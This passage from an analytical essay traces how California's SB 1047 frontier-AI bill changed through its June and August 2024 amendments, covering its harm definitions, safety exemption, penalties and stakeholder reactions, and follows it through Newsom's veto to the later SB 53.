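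The amendments also changed the harm involving autonomous crime, so that a model's conduct counted if it injured someone or stole or damaged property, and would be criminal for a human "with the necessary mental state". Mowshowitz called the mental-state wording a technical fix. Without it, a developer might have argued that a model can't commit a crime that requires intent. A commenter on his newsletter feared that the wording would make the bill much broader, because many innocent acts, such as answering a question, become crimes if a person does them with the right intent. The requirement of $500 million in damage limited this risk. The committee narrowed the clause further to serious or violent felonies, and the final text covered crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

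The privacy committee replaced the comparison. It needed another baseline because it was abolishing the exemption on which the June 5 wording depended. It also thought the old test excused too much. For example, the bill might not apply if an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife. The committee quoted the test without the words added on June 5, but its objection applies to both versions.

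Wiener and the sponsors said the test was meant only to excuse models for providing information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore excluded harms caused by information a model outputs if that information was "otherwise publicly accessible". It admitted that this was imperfect. AI systems would in effect inherit some of the protections that federal law (Section 230) gives internet services, and information might be publicly accessible only because another advanced AI had produced it.

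The August amendments addressed the second problem. To qualify for the exemption, information now had to be reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. Calvin gives the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers to help someone assemble and release a biological weapon. The papers may be public, but an ordinary person couldn't put them together, so the harm would count.

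This partly met the evaluator's concern, because the answers of earlier covered models could no longer become part of the baseline. At least for information, the comparison was again with having no covered model, which reversed the change Mowshowitz had called the most important of the June clarifications. The old absurdity about payroll didn't return, because a model now had to cause or "materially enable" the harm.

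### The exemption

The June 5 text changed the requirement for the limited duty exemption from "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had none and would not come close to one. It also added a definition stating that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", which Mowshowitz says to read "in the properly exasperated tone".

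Reasonable assurance is a term from auditing, where it means high but not absolute confidence based on sufficient evidence. The definition ruled out the strictest readings without saying how much confidence was enough. Critics in the spring had also doubted that any developer could honestly give such assurance while users could still jailbreak models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Mowshowitz answered that developers should assume jailbreaks will happen and test their models accordingly. He thought the public models of the time would pass, but accepted that more capable ones might not.

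The June 5 amendments also made the exemption harder to claim, which the post overlooks. To claim it before training, a developer had to expect lower scores on all benchmarks "relevant under subdivision (f)", the definition of a covered model. But the amendments had deleted the equivalent-performance clause, the only part of that definition that mentioned benchmarks. Developers would have had to wait for guidance from the Frontier Model Division, due by July 2026, or guess which benchmarks the bill meant. Mowshowitz's case against the cost floor relied on this route being easy to use.

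Two weeks later the privacy committee removed the exemption. It quoted the Chamber of Commerce, which had repeated its catch-22 argument, now claiming that a developer could not train a model until it knew whether the model qualified. The Senate Judiciary Committee's answer still applied, because a developer could train with precautions and claim the exemption afterwards. The privacy committee nevertheless agreed that developers were in "an impossible position".

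The committee gave a stronger reason, which was that the bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, so excusing some of them from its requirements made little sense. All developers of covered models would now have to write safety protocols and assess the risks. The committee's reasoning is coherent, but it fits poorly with its remark in the same analysis that models trained with 10^26 FLOP might be completely harmless.

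Greenblatt replied that removing the exemption would probably make compliance notably more expensive without improving safety. A developer could still argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous, but showing this would take more work, and a company behind the frontier could no longer claim an exemption before training. The change made him less sure that the bill was good, though he still thought it would probably do more good than harm.

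He is right about models that are harmless. Removing the exemption could improve safety where a developer's tests were poor, and Greenblatt himself had worried in May that developers might get away with claiming exemptions based on bad tests. He had also asked what would happen to a company that relied on another company's exemption if a court later overturned it. Removing the exemption eliminated that problem but created more work for every developer of a covered model. The Chamber's complaint had helped to remove the exemption, which its members could have used.

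The phrase "reasonable assurance" remained in the rules for safety protocols until August, when "reasonable care" replaced it.

### Penalties and damages

Mowshowitz also praises a change to section 22606, which he says now bases "damages" on average compute costs. The section actually applied this formula to civil penalties, which a violator would pay to the state. It gave no formula for the damages that courts could separately award to people who had been harmed.

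The June 5 text kept the maximum penalties of 10 and 30 percent but applied them to the cost of the training compute, at average cloud prices, instead of the whole development cost excluding labour. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at $2 per chip-hour and 16-bit precision, the compute costs $278 million, so the maximum penalty would be about $28 million for a first violation and $83 million for a later one.

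Mowshowitz is right that this made it harder for a company to shrink its penalty with creative accounting. But it left out some real costs, such as buying data and running experiments before the final training run. A company with unusually cheap computing might face a higher maximum penalty than before, while one that spent heavily on data and research might face a lower one. The privacy committee's summary still described the old formula two weeks later, but the final text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy, kept the June 5 formula.

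## What the concessions achieved: reactions, the August amendments and the veto

Some critics changed their position, mostly people who had disliked particular clauses that were then fixed. The organised opposition kept its position and grew over the summer. Mowshowitz had predicted on Twitter that the bill's most vocal opponents would not change their minds, and he recorded the first responses on June 6 in his weekly newsletter, *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?* (2024).

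### Reactions in June

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had been sceptical of the bill, approved of the new definition of a covered model. Charles Foster explained the changes without taking a side. The economist Samuel Hammond had opposed the bill a few days earlier while supporting its central idea, and the amendments met several of his objections. The entrepreneur Danielle Fong thought the amendments improved the bill but still opposed it because of its fees and her general distrust of government.

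Dean Ball was the first strong opponent to respond. He immediately acknowledged that the bill's coverage was narrower, then raised problems with the new text. It didn't explain how a developer should work out the market price of compute. The 25 percent limit on fine-tuning had no minimum cost, and it was unclear whether compute used to generate training data counted towards it. Mowshowitz agreed with Ball about prices, even though the objections resembled the "new nitpicks" he had warned about, and suggested that the Frontier Model Division publish an official figure. The legislature never adopted that idea, but in August it added a minimum cost for fine-tuning. Ball also complained that the bill was still aimed at future open models, an objection that fixing the price and compute calculations would not have addressed.

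Mowshowitz was less fair to Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the online education company Coursera, whom he accused of ignoring the changes. Ng had attacked the bill's "hazardous capability" designation in a letter in The Batch's *The AI PC Arrives, OpenAI Used For Disinformation* (2024). That issue was dated June 5, the day of the amendments, so he could hardly have taken account of them. His wider argument was that people can jailbreak even closed models and that other places might copy a law he considered "anti-competitive, anti-innovation". He still opposed the bill in August, when *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI*, an opponent's article, listed him among the academics against it, along with Ion Stoica of Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li.

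A week after the amendments, Mowshowitz (2024) wrote in *AI #68* that the debate was "modestly better than expected". He gave one section of the newsletter to "hearteningly sane reactions by many" and another to regular participants in the debate whose responses he had expected.

Investors and startups were harder to win over. *Bloomers 5 SB 1047 Support Update*, a post in an opponent's newsletter, reported that more than 140 startups led by the investment firm Y Combinator had signed a letter against the bill by early July. The post argued that Wiener's latest amendments had made the bill worse. Hardly any startups spend $100 million on a training run, so the cost floor had put nearly all of them outside the bill. But many startups build on open models from Meta and other large companies, so a law that discouraged those releases would still affect them. Mowshowitz granted in August that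 this could happen, but only if the large company couldn't release its model without being negligent, and he thought it shouldn't release the model in that case.

Many people also didn't believe the new $100 million cost floor would last. It was meant to reassure people, but it could not reassure those who thought a regulator would soon remove it. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had tried to "set the record straight" by explaining that only new legislation could change the figure. Yet Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* mentions an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident that nobody could lower it.

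Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation sponsored the bill, thought opponents would object however it was written. In a comment Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #69*, he said they would call a flexible standard too vague and a fixed number too rigid, and would warn of regulatory capture if officials could update the number. The history of the threshold partly supports him. Critics found the equivalent-performance clause unclear, so Wiener replaced it with a sum of money, which other critics then called arbitrary. But each approach has real drawbacks, as Hendrycks acknowledged, and the complaints about vagueness and rigidity did not always come from the same people.

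### The August amendments

Over the summer Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. He accepted many of its requests in August, as the bill passed through the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Mowshowitz, in *AI #78*, compared the company's letter with the result. Of its six major requests, he counted three that Anthropic got in full, two that it mostly got and one that it didn't get. Of nine smaller ones, he counted five, three and one. These include the most important:

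| Anthropic's request | Did it get it? |
|---|---|
| Limit the Attorney General's power to act before harm occurs | Mostly |
| Consider a developer's safety protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes |
| Drop the rule that cloud companies must charge uniform prices | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on customers who buy very large amounts of compute | No |
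| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Mostly |
| Set a threshold of $10 million or 10 percent for derivative models | Partly |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours | No |

The limit on enforcement was the largest concession. Suppose a developer trains a model with $278 million of compute, skips the tests in its own safety protocol and releases the model. Under the June text, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of about $28 million even if the violation caused no harm. The August text allowed that penalty only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

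The Attorney General could still ask a court to order the developer to stop. Calvin explains that the amendments brought these orders closer to existing California law, which allows them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He calls this bar high but reachable when truly necessary. The amended bill also no longer listed shutting down or deleting a model as remedies, but courts could still order other appropriate relief.

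Even after a disaster, the penalty would have been small. The $28 million in this example is under 6 percent of $500 million, the minimum damage that the bill treated as critical in a cyberattack. Most of the deterrent would have come from damages, which could include punitive damages, but that works only if the developer can pay. Mowshowitz was baffled that Anthropic, which believed very powerful AI might be near, was so opposed to enforcement before harm. A lawsuit can't retrieve a model's weights from the internet, and it is no use if the harm is large enough.

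The standard of conduct also changed, from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the ordinary test for negligence. Developers would have to act as a prudent person would in their position, weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it might prevent. A court would consider four factors, none decisive alone: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of other developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

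The August amendments removed the perjury penalty for false certificates, although Calvin notes that existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would still apply. They also removed the Frontier Model Division. Reports that would have gone to the Division would now go mainly to the Attorney General, and a nine-member board within the Government Operations Agency would issue guidance and audit rules. Mowshowitz regretted losing the Division because he wanted people inside the state government who understood frontier models.

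The August changes also strengthened the bill in one respect. It now required developers to publish their safety protocols, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. Earlier versions had required them only to give the Division a copy. Anthropic had asked for this change, which would let outside researchers, journalists and rival companies criticise a weak protocol before anything went wrong. Wiener, in a statement quoted by THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), said he had addressed industry leaders' core concerns without making every change people had requested.

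### Who moved in August

The August amendments persuaded more people than the June ones had. Hammond now called SB 1047 a "very reasonable bill" and thought it was closer to what its sponsors had wanted all along. Foster wrote that it was "not a bad bill" and that he would usually choose it over a random alternative. The journalist Timothy Lee liked the changes but wasn't convinced that the state needed such a law.

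Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had worried that a fixed FLOP threshold would gradually extend the bill to everything and that the shutdown duty might in effect ban open models. He said that earlier amendments had already resolved both concerns and that the August ones helped further. So the cost floor, the change Mowshowitz had most disliked in June, removed one of Buterin's two main objections, though Buterin did not fully endorse the bill.

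Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs, though it admitted some uncertainty and did not formally endorse the bill. In *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, Mowshowitz disputes the company's claim that Wiener had met its requests only halfway, and estimates that he met at least 75 percent of them, weighted by importance. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been covered, said that California should probably pass the bill.

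OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a four-page letter, in which Mowshowitz found only one concrete objection, that the federal government should regulate these risks. That would be a good reason to oppose state AI laws in general, but OpenAI was also supporting AB 3211, a California bill to require watermarks in AI-generated content, on the grounds that states had a role there. Catastrophic risk may need federal attention more than watermarks do, but a watermarking law would also have affected companies well beyond California.

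The amendments made little difference in Congress. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" before the August changes. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, acknowledged afterwards that it was considerably better, but she still opposed it, partly for reasons that better drafting could not have fixed. She saw little evidence for the risks, thought the thresholds were arbitrary, feared the effect on open models and wanted the federal government to handle weapons threats.

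### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball's *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024) is a more revealing response because Ball had hoped for a "workable compromise", if only to show that people who disagreed could reach one. He thought Anthropic's letter was sensible, but after reading the amended bill he concluded that most of the important flaws remained.

The Frontier Model Division had been the first of his three main criticisms, but abolishing it didn't satisfy him. He thought it survived "in all but name" in the new board, whose guidance was likely to become binding in practice. Developers only had to consider that guidance, but a court might well penalize a company for considering it and not following it.

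Ball also objected to how the compromise handled liability. He read Anthropic's proposal as making a developer's safety plan largely determine whether it was liable for a catastrophe, though he admitted that some people disputed this reading. The amended bill made the plan one consideration among several. Ball feared that this would amount to strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. That overstates the problem, because a developer could still defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care, and the harm also had to result from its own conduct. But a developer couldn't be sure in advance that a jury would find its care reasonable, especially after a mass-casualty attack, and Ball was right that Anthropic's approach, as he understood it, would have given more certainty.

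Ball also argued that the bill ignored trade-offs, such as when a safeguard makes an open model less useful. Mowshowitz correctly replied that judging reasonable care means weighing trade-offs. Ball's objection about classified information was better, because some safety tests involve such information about weapons and the bill gave the Attorney General access to unredacted safety protocols. An exception for federal contracts covered some of these cases, but only for work with the federal agency concerned.

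Ball's deepest objection was to basing policy on predictions rather than known facts. He compared the bill to a law from 1984 making computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with a computer, which is much broader than anything in the August text. But he accepted that if AI were about to become as dangerous as the bill's supporters feared, the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to respond. He didn't think there was enough evidence of that. Wiener could not have met this objection by changing the bill's wording. Ball half admitted this when he wondered whether he was simply reacting to any compromise on a bill he had always thought fundamentally flawed.

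Mowshowitz concluded that Ball would always have found a reason to oppose "any remotely similar California bill". Ball suggested that the bill was really about making legislators feel important, and repeated his original description of it as California's effort to "strangle AI".

### From "severely weakened" to "still a good bill"

By August, Mowshowitz had also changed his mind about the cost floor, though he never announced it. The floor had dismayed him in June. Two weeks later, in *AI #69*, he wrote that the bill might be better with only the dollar threshold and no FLOP threshold, because that would be "cleaner". He also credited the $100 million threshold with limiting the damage from the loss of the exemption, which would otherwise have been "quite bad". His August guide opens with that threshold as the one thing everybody should know about the bill.

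His original worry appears near the end of the guide, in a list of ways the bill might now be too weak. He asks whether the threshold will become too high as prices fall and algorithms improve, and he doesn't deny it. He answers the whole list with "It's still a good bill, sir", because the bill would let the public see what the leading companies were doing, which he thought the country needed most. He would have preferred a stronger bill, but he judged that the August changes had reduced its drawbacks far more than its benefits.

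The guide's tone is partly due to timing. In June Mowshowitz was trying to influence a bill that Wiener could still rewrite, and in August he was defending one that was about to face its last votes. But he had also come to value the bill for different reasons. The loss of penalties before harm and the lack of coverage for a model trained for $90 million matter a great deal if the bill is meant to stop any dangerous model from being released, but they matter less if its main purpose is to make the leading developers publish their safety plans.

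Some supporters questioned how much the bill would still achieve. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, considered it an improvement on current law, especially for whistleblowers, but thought the August changes were bad for its central aim of overseeing extremely powerful systems. The researcher David Manheim said it was now unlikely to materially reduce the risk from dangerous models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, noted that it did "remarkably little" given how fiercely people were fighting over it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* called the new version less ambitious but probably better overall.

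Manheim's verdict seems too pessimistic. In 2024 no American law required AI companies to publish a safety plan or protected their employees who reported catastrophic risks. But he was right that a company willing to publish a poor plan and endure the criticism would have had little else to fear until something went wrong.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. The amendments did not reduce opposition in the Senate, where only one senator had voted against the broader, stricter version in May.

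Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules didn't depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

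The June amendments made it easier for Newsom to raise the first objection, that the bill covered only the "most expensive" models. They added the cost floor, without which he could not have made that objection in quite the same way. They also removed the equivalent-performance clause, which would have given Wiener a partial answer because it covered smaller models that matched the general performance of a large one.

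But the old clause would not have covered the specialised models that Newsom described. A small model trained only on biological data might help design a pathogen and still do badly on general benchmarks. The bill had also relied on size since its introduction, so he could have made most of the same argument against the Senate version. Keeping the wider definition probably would not have satisfied him either, since he had warned in May against overregulating AI.

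His complaint about basic functions stems more from the privacy committee's decision to abolish the limited duty exemption. Without that exemption for large but harmless models, it was easier to call the bill heavy-handed.

### Concession after the veto

Scott Alexander, looking back on the campaign in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, didn't think any opponents had changed their minds or admitted a mistake. This is too sweeping, given Hammond and Foster, but it fits the companies and investors who led the opposition. Alexander saw some benefit in their refusal to change position, because opponents had called the bill a plot by the big AI companies to capture their regulators, and then OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. He hoped this had discredited the argument a little for "the next fight".

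In 2025, Wiener wrote SB 53, in which he conceded much more. The law has no general duty of reasonable care, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audits. It keeps the published safety plans and the whistleblower protections, and it gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, the period Anthropic had requested without success in 2024. Large developers that break their own published frameworks can be fined up to $1 million, whether or not anyone has been harmed. These fines are far smaller than the penalties in SB 1047, but the August amendments had removed penalties for violations that caused no harm, unless there was an imminent threat.

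This time Anthropic endorsed the bill outright and Newsom signed it, despite its size threshold. The extra concessions don't fully explain this. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, to advise on frontier AI. Their report had recommended more transparency, so the bill he signed was close to his own advisers' proposal.

Dean Ball also approved of how the new bill was written. In August 2025 he wrote that its drafters had respected technical reality and shown some restraint. Mowshowitz had been wrong to think that no similar California bill could satisfy Ball, though the one that did lacked SB 1047's liability rules.
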